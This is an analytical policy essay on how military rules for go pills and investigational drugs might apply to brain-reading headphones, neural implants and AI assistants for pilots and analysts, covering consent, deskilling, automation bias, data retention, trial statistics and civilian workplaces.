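Better software may not make up for few electrodes. *BrainCodes* (2026) tested several AI models on recordings from consumer and in-ear devices. The best one sorted in-ear recordings into stages of sleep with a balanced accuracy (the average across the categories) of 53 per cent. It reached 59 per cent on imagined movements recorded with a four-electrode headband. Neither task is fatigue detection, but a commander would need much higher accuracy to ground a pilot.

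In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2025) add that a headset might correctly detect attention without showing whether the wearer is focused on work or a phone. People might also concentrate harder because they know someone is monitoring them, so a trial that compared a headset with no headset could find a benefit even if the readings were meaningless. A fairer test would give the comparison group headsets that report random scores.

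No published study appears to show that a headphone's fatigue score predicts mistakes by military personnel on real missions.

### Training and aircraft that respond to brain signals

In September 2024 the Air Force selected Arctop, another neurotechnology company, for a $1.25 million contract to develop training simulations for cadets. According to Arctop (2024), its software will decode cadets' brain activity during an exercise, and AI from a second company, BigBear.ai, will change the exercise in response. The system does not stimulate the brain, but it is closed-loop because the cadet does not approve each change.

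Adjusting the difficulty may help cadets learn, but it makes their results harder to compare. If the software mistakes a loose electrode for mental overload, one cadet might get an easier exercise than a classmate and miss practice that both will need. The Air Force would notice this only if it recorded the adjustments.

The service's research laboratory has a more ambitious project, the Individualized Neural Learning System. Jordan's *AFRL neurotechnology partnership aims to accelerate learning* describes it as a closed-loop platform that would alter trainees' mental states while they learn a skill.

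Army researchers want to use similar monitoring in flight, though this work is still at the research stage. In *USAARL researchers help aviators fight fatigue* (Lagasse, 2025), Amanda Kelley of the Army's aeromedical laboratory says it could warn pilots when their performance is at risk or let automation take over some of their tasks. A false warning is a nuisance, but a mistaken handover could take a task away from a pilot who was coping well during a difficult manoeuvre. The Army is also testing a virtual-reality tool called NeuroTrainer with pilots of the 101st Combat Aviation Brigade, according to *Army pilots are trying virtual reality to stay more alert in flight* (Myers, 2026).

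### AI assistants for pilots and headsets for soldiers

The largest project for pilots is a four-year agreement between US Special Operations Command and Beacon AI, a California company. Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Contract Will Give Military Pilots Access to More AI* (2026) valued it at $50 million in April, and Beacon AI says the ceiling is $49.5 million. The software uses data on the aircraft, weather, route and pilot's actions to advise the crew. Other parts of the system plan routes around threats and storms, and monitor the crew's bodies and surroundings.

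The agreement pays for a prototype but includes a production clause intended to speed up the move to routine use. Beacon AI also describes the platform as a coach that analyses crews' performance, so pilots who accept the assistant's help may be providing evidence of how well they fly without it.

In September 2025, the Army chose Anduril and Rivet to build prototype headsets for soldiers on the ground, combining night vision with maps, drone feeds and AI. Anduril's agreement was worth $159 million and Rivet's $195 million. The programme, Soldier Borne Mission Command, followed an earlier effort with Microsoft. In a 2022 field test of Microsoft's headset, most soldiers reported at least one symptom such as headache, eyestrain or nausea. Of those who felt discomfort, more than 80 per cent felt it within three hours. The Pentagon's operational testing office reported these problems, and the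 Army had the headset redesigned.

Those soldiers had a safeguard other than consent, because a testing office outside the Army examined the equipment before the Army issued it widely. But a short field test, like the ground test for go pills, can miss harms that develop slowly, such as a soldier losing the ability to navigate without a digital map.

### Paragraph 3.7

Among the US rules on enhancement, paragraph 3.7 of Air Force Special Operations Command's Instruction 48-1010 comes closest to covering the new wearables. It deals with products that aim to improve performance rather than treat a medical problem, such as biofeedback monitors and devices that track sleep or heart rate. It sets three conditions for using a device:

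1. An office under the command's surgeon must approve it for the command's personnel.
2. It must not require a prescription. If it does, it falls outside the paragraph's definition of performance enhancement.
3. If it belongs to a research study, personnel may use it only as part of that study.

Neurable's headphones show how these conditions apply in sequence. During the Air Force's research, the devices must stay in the study, and research rules protect the volunteers. Afterwards, the headphones would probably meet the second condition, since anyone can buy a pair. *Neurable Launches $499 AI Headphones That Read Brain Waves* (Leong, 2026) covered the latest consumer model in October. The surgeon's office could then approve the military version, and units could start using it.

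Paragraph 3.7 would not require the wearer's consent at that point, and it sets no limit on who sees the data or how long anyone keeps it. Approval by a medical office is still useful because its staff can reject a device that is unsafe or does not work. But the paragraph describes the danger mainly as inappropriate use of unvetted products, which could lead to "adverse actions for the provider". It offers no remedy to a wearer whose score is wrong.

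The same paragraph sets stricter rules for dietary supplements. Someone on flight status needs a clinician's approval before taking one, and the medical record must list the product and the reason for taking it. A headset that recorded the same person's brain activity for eight hours a day would not need an individual entry in that record. Aircrew have more protection with go pills, because they must receive counselling and sign a consent form before taking one.

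The instruction applies only to this command and to reserve and Guard units assigned to it on mobilisation, so it may not cover the 194th, the other customer for Neurable's system.

### Why an AI assistant needs nobody's consent

If Beacon AI's assistant worked well and the command installed it on every transport aircraft, it would become issued equipment, like a new radar. The consent rules for research, medical care and investigational drugs would not apply, and pilots could not refuse to use it. An official might decide that paragraph 3.7, which refers to any "device or technology", covers the assistant, but that would add only the surgeon's approval.

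Erler and Müller's distinction between enhancements and tools helps explain this gap. An enhancement changes how a person functions. A calculator is usually just a tool, because it gives the right answer without making its user any better at arithmetic. On this view, an AI assistant that does part of a pilot's thinking is also a tool, and there seems to be little reason to ask for the pilot's consent.

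This reasoning is sound for a tool that leaves its user unchanged. But someone who stops doing arithmetic may get worse at it, and the same could happen to a pilot who stops planning routes. The distinction identifies products that raise performance above normal, but it can miss tools that weaken their users' abilities over time.

| Product | Stage in 2026 | Main rules | Must the user agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
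| Neurable's headphones | Research and development | Research rules, and paragraph 3.7 in special operations | Yes, during research |
| Arctop's training system | Development | Research rules while researchers study cadets | Yes, during research |
| Beacon AI's assistant | Prototype | Purchasing and flight-safety rules | Only if researchers study the crew |
| Army headsets | Prototype | Purchasing and testing rules | Only if researchers study the soldiers |
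| GenAI.mil | Routine use | Department policy on AI and security | No |

### What defence AI policy owes the user

US defence policy on AI mostly concerns how well systems work and whom they might harm. In 2020 the Defense Department adopted the principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires the weapons to allow people to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and to have controls that trained operators can readily understand. These rules help operators avoid wrongful attacks, but none gives them a right to refuse a system or to keep practising without it.

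Ordinary purchasing policy imposes a more direct duty. A 2022 instruction on human systems integration, the practice of designing equipment around its users, requires programme managers to consider workload, training, safety and occupational health. A manager could treat skill loss as a training problem and budget for practice without AI. But managers owe this duty to the programme, so a pilot could not use it to demand that practice. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 also set up a board that can waive requirements not fixed by statute, so even this protection may be waived to save time.

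A White House framework of October 2024 came closer to protecting staff by calling for extra safeguards when AI plays a significant part in decisions about government employees' promotion, performance or health. The next administration ordered a review of its predecessor's AI policies in January 2025, and it is unclear how much of the framework is still in force.

### Lost skill and misplaced trust

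The best-known study of skill loss after AI use comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4 per cent of 795 patients to 22.4 per cent of 648.

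The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also did not show whether the doctors' skill would return with practice. The result probably applies best to military jobs that involve searching images for rare targets, such as analysing drone footage. It is weaker evidence about flying or planning, which use different skills.

Aviation also offers some evidence, though from older automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. An AI assistant would take over more of the mental work, so this small study suggests that armed forces should test pilots' unaided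 judgement as well as their aircraft handling.

Users may also trust bad advice before they lose any skill. In *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024), 558 people across two experiments identified enemies and civilians in a simulated drone mission. A robot then agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. When it disagreed, people reversed their decision 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. The participants were members of the public with no military training, and nobody's life was at stake. Trained operators might resist bad advice better, though they would also be more tired and under more pressure.

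Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and those who knew more were less likely to. If this holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could be worse than none, because it might give them confidence in the software without the ability to spot its mistakes.

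The most serious military evidence of overtrust in automation comes from real operations. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system worked largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust its software. Two accidents are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that military training does not reliably prevent overtrust and can even encourage it.

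No published trial appears to have measured how well military pilots or analysts perform without a modern AI assistant after months of using one. A service could do this fairly simply by testing people before they receive the software, retesting them at regular intervals with it turned off, and comparing them with colleagues who have not yet received it.

### Health records or fitness scores?

Neurotechnology developers and researchers disagree about who should benefit from neural data. James Giordano, now at the National Defense University, told Military Times in a personal capacity that the data should serve only the individual's wellbeing. He wants consent to be continuous, with no penalty for opting out. Molnar describes Neurable's feedback as informational and centred on the user. But in its award summary, his company also promises feedback to commanders and a standard measure of cognitive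 readiness across units, which would make it much easier to rank people.

There is a reasonable case for telling a commander that a pilot is too tired to fly, because others could die in a crash. The case for storing the pilot's fatigue score is weaker. A warning before take-off doesn't require keeping the score, and a five-year record of the pilot's worst scores might influence a promotion board that knows nothing about the device's errors. Sean Pauzauskie, a neurologist at the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for legal protection of brain data, worries that superiors could discriminate against people whose brains do not respond to training as expected.

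William Aue of the Air Force Research Laboratory says his laboratory anonymises data during experiments and fully informs participants. Anonymity is a good protection in research, but a system that alerts commanders cannot provide it, because they have to know which pilot is tired. Anonymised recordings may also be traceable to individuals. Pauzauskie notes that algorithms can already narrow down a person's identity from laboratory EEG. *BrainPhone* (2026) examines whether speech and identity can be inferred from brain signals alone, using recordings of 20 people who read ten digits aloud at a computer while wearing a consumer headset. That task is much simpler than holding a conversation on duty.

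The law leaves much of this to the employer. By January 2026, California, Colorado, Connecticut and Montana protected neural data in their consumer privacy laws, according to Marine Corps Times, but such laws do not cover the Pentagon. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what federal agencies may do with personal records, but officials within an agency can share them when their duties require it. UNESCO's warning to employers against profiling staff is not binding.

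No public US programme uses brain data to judge loyalty, but in 2022 a Chinese research institute in Hefei claimed to have used brain waves and facial expressions to measure how Communist Party members responded to political education. It then deleted the announcement. There is no good evidence that the method worked, though an employer who believed it did could still harm someone's career.

### The cognitive tests already in use

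The Pentagon already collects extensive data on how well its personnel think, using computer tests rather than EEG. In August 2024 it ordered baseline tests to help doctors detect brain injury from weapon blasts. The tests measure the speed and accuracy of attention, memory and thinking. *Defense Health Care* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, found that 198,161 recruits took one in the 2025 financial year. By the end of that year the services had tested 119,479 of the 138,488 active-duty personnel at high risk from blasts, or 86 per cent. The department plans to extend the tests to everyone and repeat them every five years.

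The stated purpose of the testing is health, and GAO does not report that anyone has used the results in promotion decisions. A doctor can compare a baseline with a test taken after an injury, but a commander could use the same comparison to see that a sergeant's memory has declined. Some of the 73 service members GAO interviewed believed that reporting symptoms could harm their careers, and a few feared a medical discharge. Others saw no stigma in seeking care, so attitudes probably depend a lot on the unit.

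Using these scores to judge fitness could also make them unreliable as health data. Sports doctors already worry that athletes deliberately do badly on baseline tests so that a later concussion will not keep them from playing. Soldiers who expected to lose their jobs if their scores fell would have the same reason to cheat, and doctors would miss some of the injuries the programme is meant to find. EEG is harder to fake, but a soldier can still loosen an electrode or leave the headphones off.

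The services have been much slower to record the blasts themselves. By the end of the 2025 financial year, the Army had started exposure tracking for fewer than 2 per cent of about 142,000 potentially exposed soldiers, mainly because too few specialists were available to do it. Many soldiers therefore have official records of their cognitive performance but not of the blasts that might explain a decline.

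## Which of the old rules can govern brain-computer interfaces and AI-augmented staff

The rules for go pills and investigational drugs suit a product with fixed contents that works for a few hours and then leaves the body. Three newer products show which of those rules would still protect people. Neurable plans a headphone that scores its wearer's fatigue and sends the score to a commander. An implant, which no force has publicly issued, would let a healthy operator control drones through electrodes inside the skull. An AI assistant advises a pilot on routes or picks out images for an analyst.

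| Military rule | Headphone | Implant | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try other remedies first | Carries over | Carries over | Carries over |
| Voluntary use | Needs changing | Carries over | Fails if the assistant filters the work |
| Trial before duty | Needs changing | Fails, because a trial needs surgery | Needs changing |
| Limits on duration | Needs changing | Carries over only in part | Needs changing |
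| Excluded roles | Needs changing | Carries over | Needs changing |
| Logged use with periodic review | Needs changing | Carries over | Needs changing |
| Waiver only at the highest level, with an expiry date | Fails, with no consent rule to waive | Fails | Only the expiry date carries over |
| Care after service | Needs changing | Carries over, but must last longer | Needs changing |

### Other remedies and voluntary use

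Air Force Special Operations Command makes commanders try better schedules, rest and extra crew before they authorise go pills. This rule works for all three products because each is a tempting alternative to more staff. It costs less, and somebody else bears the side effects. Before issuing headphones, a commander should also have to say who will take over after a bad fatigue score. The score doesn't make the pilot less tired, so without a relief crew the commander gains only a record that the pilot was exhausted.

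Many officers think personnel should be able to refuse an enhancement. *Neuroenhancements in the Military* (Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 332 people at Britain's staff college, nearly all of them mid-ranking officers. About 74 per cent agreed that personnel should be allowed to refuse an order to take enhancement pills, though officers with more deployments were less likely to agree. About 89 per cent thought people should decide freely whether to join research on neural implants. The sample included no enlisted personnel, and the respondents were more likely to give such an order than to receive one. Fewer than three in ten of those invited took part.

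The rule that use must be voluntary applies unchanged to the implant, since anyone who declines it can use a hand controller. The rule is harder to uphold with the headphone, because pilots who are allowed to take it off have little real choice if flying requires a score from it. The service should accept other evidence of fitness, such as a sleep record or a short reaction test, and apply the same standard to everyone.

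An analyst may have no way to refuse an AI assistant if they receive only the images that a classifier ranks highest. Managers can also informally require staff to use AI. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official described an "edict" that staff must run every product through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. It was partly meant to make people learn a new skill, which is reasonable, but it took away their choice without any of the checks that apply to a go pill. A general right to refuse software is probably unrealistic, as it would be for radar. Users could instead have the right to see the unfiltered material, overrule the advice and record their reasons.

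### Trials, time limits and excluded roles

The ground test for go pills checks the individual as well as the drug. Officers in workshops run by Sattler and colleagues said they would be more comfortable with enhancements that had already been tested on the people who would use them in action. One session is not enough to test the headphone, because the tester needs to compare the score with the wearer's own performance when rested and after a night without sleep.

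A volunteer cannot try an implant for a day. Practising the task with a cap of scalp electrodes would show whether they can learn it, but not how they would react to surgery or to living with the device. The best substitute for a trial is a long supervised period between surgery and any operational duty, with the right to stop at any point.

An AI assistant is easy to try, but a useful trial has to include some wrong advice. If the assistant is always right, the trial will show little about how someone responds to its mistakes. Kamienski, in *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, cites an experiment in which people followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 per cent of the time.

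Limits on duration need more rethinking. A go-pill authorisation lasts up to six months, and doctors cap the daily dose. The equivalent for the headphone is a limit on when it records and how long anyone keeps the data. Off-duty recording would be the first thing to cut. A limit on hours of use could reduce an operator's reliance on an implant, but the electrodes stay in the brain even when the implant isn't in use. The most important limit for the AI assistant is how long someone can go without doing the work unaided.

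The special operations rules already ban go pills in some roles, such as flying drones. A similar rule could ban implants in any job where a brain signal alone would release a weapon. For the headphone, it makes more sense to ban certain uses of the score, such as promotion and discipline, than to ban the device from certain jobs.

Units should keep the AI assistant out of certain tasks, especially independent checks. If two analysts each miss 5 per cent of targets and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.25 per cent of targets will get past both. But if both see only what the same assistant selects, and it leaves out 5 per cent of the targets, they will together miss at least 5 per cent. That is no better than one analyst working without the assistant, even though two people have signed the report.

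### Logs, waivers and care after service

Go-pill logs record tablets, and software can count uses far more easily. The count is less informative, because someone who opens an assistant 50 times may have made 50 careful checks or handed over 50 decisions. Setting a target for the count also makes it unreliable. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Less Is More*, studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped close to 200, and 31 per cent of the queries were repeated or off-task. When the company revised the scheme and halved the target, queries fell by 30 per cent, and padding accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall.

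A log for an AI assistant should therefore record the software version, the advice given and whether the user accepted it. The review should compare performance with and without the assistant. The implant's log should record the version and any stimulation. The headphone produces too much data, so the service should keep the alerts that people acted on and delete the recordings.

The waiver rule cannot protect users of the headphone or assistant, because a unit can issue either as equipment without asking for consent. No official at any level should be able to grant a waiver for the implant, since the effects of brain surgery would outlast any expiry date. An expiry date is still a good idea for software, where any exemption from testing or unaided practice could require a named senior official's signature and lapse unless that official renews it.

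Care after service matters most for implants, given what happened to people when the companies that made their implants failed. In the staff-college survey, 96 per cent agreed that personnel should learn before surgery whether they can keep a military implant after leaving. Only 24 per cent agreed that an enhancing implant belongs to the military, and 27 per cent disagreed. Sattler and colleagues also mention people who had to return advanced prosthetic hands after a trial. Some of them found giving up the prosthesis worse than losing the original hand.

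Ethics committees do not always settle in advance what will happen to a neural implant when a trial ends. *To Explant or not to Explant Neural Implants*, a study of Dutch committees, describes one that wanted participants to be able to choose between switching the device off, removing part of it and removing all of it. In another trial, participants learned their options only after the trial had ended. A recruit needs to know these options before deciding whether to have surgery.

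Care for someone leaving a job where they used an AI assistant would mean retraining them in any skill they have become worse at without it. Care for a headphone wearer would mean giving them a copy of their health data and deleting the rest of the data.

### The go-pill procedure rewritten for an AI assistant

Suppose 40 analysts search drone footage for vehicles, and their unit is about to receive an AI assistant that ranks the clips and marks likely targets. The go-pill procedure might then look like this. Its numbers are illustrative.

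1. **Trigger.** The commander records why more staff, shorter shifts or fewer requests for footage would not clear the backlog. The unit uses the assistant only when there are more clips than a full shift can watch. Tiredness alone is not a reason to turn it on, because tired analysts may be worse at noticing its errors. The authorisation expires after six months.
2. **Choice.** Each analyst receives a written account of what the assistant does, what it records and who can see the records. Anyone who declines works on unassisted clips at the same grade.
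3. **Trial.** Before using the assistant on duty, each analyst searches old footage for 60 known targets, 30 with the assistant and 30 without, in random order. The analyst also sees ten clips on which the assistant is deliberately wrong, and passes by following that advice no more than three times.
4. **Duty without the assistant.** Everyone works one shift in five unaided and takes an unaided test every three months.
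5. **Log.** The unit records the software version and whether analysts accepted the advice. Supervisors mix 200 old clips with known targets into each quarter's work. They also have someone watch a random 2 per cent of the clips that the assistant ranked lowest, since otherwise nobody would find out what it had hidden. The commander sees totals for the unit, while individual results go to a training officer with no say in promotion.
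6. **Stop rule.** Any analyst can turn the assistant off for a clip without asking. The unit stops using it if analysts miss 17 or more of the 200 known targets in a quarter, or if the supplier changes the model. If an analyst's unaided score falls by a tenth in two tests running, that person works without the assistant until it recovers.

The individual trial would reliably catch only heavy over-reliance. Someone who follows wrong advice 80 per cent of the time would almost never pass, but someone who follows it half the time would pass about once in six attempts. More test clips would help, but staff would spend more time away from duty.

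The stop rule also involves a compromise, because a lower threshold would catch more failures but cause more false stops. If analysts normally miss 5 per cent of targets, the unit would expect ten misses a quarter. A threshold of 17 misses would stop a good system by chance about once in 40 quarters and catch a doubling of the miss rate nearly four times in five.

Unaided shifts reduce output. If an analyst watches 100 clips a shift alone and 150 with the assistant, working one shift in five unaided brings the average to 140, about 7 per cent less than with constant use. In return, the unit can keep working if the software fails. It also has regular unaided work for people who decline the assistant, so they need not lose their posts.

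A pilot would do most of the unaided practice in a simulator and would receive deliberately wrong advice only there. The trigger might be a sudden change of route in bad weather, and the test would cover tracking position and fuel as well as handling the aircraft.

### What a trial without harm can rule out

If *n* people try a device and none suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm might still be above zero. If each person independently has a probability *p* of harm, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

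*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends a simpler approximation, 3/*n*, for samples above 30. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

| People tested, none harmed | Exact upper limit | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

If none of 300 trial participants suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm could still be as high as 1 per cent. If a service then gave the device to 20,000 people, as many as 200 could be harmed. The Army's brain-stimulation study in rested soldiers had 27 participants, so a harm that none of them suffered could still affect about one soldier in ten.

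The observations must also be independent. If 30 pilots each make ten flights with a headset, the 300 flights test only 30 people, so the limit for a harm that depends on the individual, such as a tendency to seizures, is 10 per cent. The calculation also applies within subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes. If 45 of 300 participants are women, the limit for women alone is nearly 7 per cent.

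A trial that finds no harm is evidence only about the harms it looked for and the period it covered. Three hundred one-day trials could not rule out a loss of skill after a year. Skill loss is also a rise in the error rate rather than a yes-or-no event, because everyone makes some mistakes anyway. A trial needs about 1,060 targets in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a 5 per cent miss rate from an 8 per cent one. The 40 analysts would provide 1,200, but that might not be enough, because mistakes by the same person tend to be alike.

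### Why an update may need a new count

A clean safety record is evidence about the version people used. Suppose 300 people use one version without harm, the supplier replaces the model, and 40 people then use the new version without harm. Judging from those 40 alone, the new version's harm rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. How much the earlier 300 users' experience still counts depends on what the supplier changed.

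If a patch improves encryption and the software still gives identical outputs on a stored set of test cases, there is little reason to repeat the trial with people. There is more reason to repeat it for a new language model or a new decoder for brain signals, even one that is more accurate on average. For example, if an old model missed 5 per cent of vehicles, mostly at night, and its replacement misses 4 per cent, mostly under trees, analysts who learned to double-check night footage might do worse with the new model until they learn its weaknesses.

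Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies automation bias, spoke to Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* when the department began replacing Anthropic's model Claude. She expected a slightly higher risk of over-reliance at first, because people would be looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most experienced users may need the most retraining because they have built the most habits around the old model.

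Devices that adapt to each user make counting even harder. After six months, 300 users may have 300 slightly different devices, so one person's safe experience is weaker evidence that the device will be safe for the next person. A military service could limit how far the devices may adapt and test them at those limits.

### Where software and implants differ from a drug

The behaviour of an implant or AI assistant can change overnight, unlike the active ingredient in a 5-milligram Dexedrine tablet. According to Schroder and colleagues, the software on newer brain implants can be changed after surgery, but regulators control it much less tightly than the hardware. Carter (2026) writes in *Cognitive Sovereignty and the Neurosecurity Governance Gap* that an implant could be medically safe and properly encrypted and still influence its user's decisions, and that no existing regulator is responsible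 for monitoring that influence.

A military service can make software behave more like a drug by fixing the version and treating each major change as a new product. This is sensible, but a frozen version keeps its security flaws, and an implant with a known flaw is dangerous too. The service would have to approve urgent security fixes quickly, while checking that they had not changed the device's effect on the user.

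Drugs also wear off, although dependence can outlast the last dose. Lost skills, however, may not come back by themselves, and copies of neural data may never disappear. Regular unaided work can limit the loss of skill, though nobody has shown how much practice military jobs would need. The only dependable way to prevent lasting copies of neural data is not to store the recording.

Software suppliers can also keep control of their product after delivery, whereas a drug manufacturer cannot remotely change or recall tablets that a flight surgeon already has. Software users can lose a tool because of a dispute in which they have no part. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using it for all lawful purposes, designated the company a supply-chain risk and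 began a six-month phase-out. It said it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the restrictions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, including for intelligence analysis through the Maven system, Prensa Libre reported in *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Analysts who relied on the model had to change how they worked, whichever side was right about the contract.

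The usual answer to dependence on one supplier is to have several. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of the change, told reporters that relying on one model had been a mistake and that Maven's users preferred the newest ChatGPT. He had an interest in saying that the change went well, and users can prefer a model without making fewer errors with it. Still, the episode suggests that a force can replace an AI assistant within months. It could not replace an implant that quickly, so an advance guarantee of repairs is more important for implants.

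### Can someone withdraw consent while a closed-loop device is on?

A pilot who dislikes the effect of a go pill can think it over after the drug wears off and refuse the next one. A closed-loop device allows no such break unless someone builds one in. It keeps adjusting the brain, perhaps including the mood or caution that the wearer would rely on to decide whether to stop. Kamienski points out that people usually notice the effect of caffeine or another stimulant, whereas such a device works without the wearer's awareness. If so, a soldier's continued use of the device is weak evidence that the soldier still agrees to it.

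*Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* builds on a real case to imagine a person with a closed-loop implant for depression who attends a close friend's funeral. The device registers grief as worsening depression and counteracts it, so the person feels little sadness and behaves inappropriately. A military device might likewise treat fear as a fault even when it is the right response to a bad plan. With less fear, the soldier might see no reason to switch the device off.

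*The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) discusses a patient who became manic from brain stimulation and could not give valid consent while it was on. Dutch doctors reported a case of this kind in 2004. With the stimulator off, the man could reason clearly but Parkinson's disease left him severely disabled. In that state he chose to have it switched back on, although this meant living in a psychiatric hospital.

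People who develop these devices share some of the concern. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, 57 per cent of the researchers interviewed raised worries about patients' autonomy and control. But *Deep Brain Stimulation for Consciousness Disorders* cites a review which found that personality changes received far more attention in the ethics literature than their likelihood justified. A headset that passes a weak current through the scalp would probably have smaller effects than electrodes deep in the brain.

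The problem is not entirely new, since Benzedrine could also impair judgement without the user noticing. That was manageable because the drug wore off. A closed-loop device could have the same safeguard if the service scheduled regular periods without stimulation and used one of them to ask the wearer whether to continue. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, assumes that any processing that determines whether consent is valid must take place in the user's own brain. On that assumption, an answer given with the device off should count. For a stimulation headset, the break should last at least a day to let any lingering effect fade.

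The case for the "off" answer is weaker when someone has lived with an implant for years. In *Consent in flux*, Zhao and Lin (2026) separate two questions: whether a person validly consented before surgery, and whether their earlier agreement to removal still has authority after the device has become part of how they act. One user of a robotic arm stopped saying she had moved the arm and began to say "I moved my arm". Nobody can know before surgery what losing that would be like. Zhao and Lin therefore want researchers to ask for consent periodically, continue ethical review while the implant is in place, and treat leaving a study as a separate decision from having the implant removed.

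One objection is that people can bind themselves in advance, as when a patient writes instructions for future care. Zhao and Lin reply that doctors do not normally enforce such instructions against a competent patient who has changed their mind. That rule works well for devices that don't affect the user's judgement, such as a robotic arm or a seizure warning, but less well for a device that regulates mood or caution, because the user's competence is then in doubt. A soldier with such a device might reasonably ask in advance for it to be switched off if they become reckless and insist that they are fine.

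The service could reduce the conflict by treating stimulation and surgery differently. It should stop stimulation whenever the wearer asks, whether the device is on or off at the time. A pause is usually easy to reverse in a healthy person, although a patient who depends on stimulation would need medical care. Nobody should remove an implant from a competent person who wants to keep it merely because they agreed to removal years earlier. An independent doctor should also be able to pause stimulation, since a commander may like a device that makes soldiers bolder.

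Richter would accept handing lower-level tasks to a device as long as the user can understand, challenge and interrupt what it does. Richter also recognises that asking permission before every pulse would be impractical. A wearer could instead set a maximum level in advance, see a record of each day's stimulation and have an off switch that no one else can disable. These measures make it more believable that the wearer still consents, but they don't prove it. A service should therefore start with devices that only advise the wearer, and use closed-loop stimulation in healthy people only if advice is not enough.

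### What transfers to civilian employers

Civilian staff can resign without risking a court martial, and they have more ways to sue than soldiers do. But someone with a mortgage may not be able to afford to leave, and most private employers in the United States can dismiss a person who refuses to use a tool. American workers' compensation schemes pay for most injuries at work without proof of fault, but in return they generally bar workers from suing their employer for negligence.

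Many employers already press staff to use AI. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that some require staff to use a set number of tokens, the units of text that AI models process, or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reported that people felt pressed to use AI even when it slowed them down, and that some lied about how much it had helped. Human Resources Director's *Workers who skip AI tools are paying for it with their jobs* (2026) cites Gallup data showing that people who did not use AI were more likely to lose their jobs. That doesn't prove that not using AI caused the job losses, because non-users may have worked in jobs that were already at risk.

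Using AI can also count against people. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors had a 68 per cent chance of trusting an employee's report if it was written without AI, and 24 per cent if the employee had used it. An employee could therefore get into trouble for refusing the assistant and lose a manager's trust for using it. This is a strong reason to keep individual usage logs away from people who decide on promotion.

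Some would say that military cases are too exceptional to guide civilian rules. Armed forces can order people to risk death, and an enemy may exploit any delay. Sattler and colleagues quote the view that military personnel have nothing close to an ordinary patient's right of self-determination. Civilian aviation bans the stimulants that military pilots may take. On this view, copying military rules would bring military assumptions into offices where no lives are at stake.

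The opposing view is that extreme cases make common pressures easier to see. A military flight surgeon and a company doctor have a similar conflict of interest because each works for the patient's employer. A pilot who may lose a mission and an analyst who may lose a bonus both have a reason to accept an enhancement they do not want. Military rules can even protect people better than civilian practice does. A special operations pilot gets counselling, a consent form and a trial dose before using a go pill, but an office worker may be given an AI tool and a monthly target without any comparable safeguards.

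The opposing view is more persuasive for safeguards that protect people from whoever controls their job. Trying other remedies first, testing staff by giving them wrong advice, keeping up unaided skills and limiting access to logs all make sense in a hospital or a bank. Gong and colleagues' results suggest that dropping high usage targets may do an employer little harm. After their company halved its target, the change in genuine work queries was too small to distinguish from chance, and sales staff's monthly sales rose by 7 per cent. But military rules that allow pressure because of combat should not transfer to civilian work. A civilian employer has no good claim to a consent waiver, and can usually hire another person for the night shift.

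Headphones that detect fatigue are a closer case, because a tired lorry driver, like a tired pilot, can kill people. The European Union's AI Act bans most systems that infer workers' emotions from biometric data, with exceptions for medical and safety purposes, but it does not count fatigue as an emotion. An employer could reasonably use a reliable alert to take a driver off the road. It would have much less reason to keep the driver's fatigue score after the shift, or to monitor an accountant's fatigue at all.

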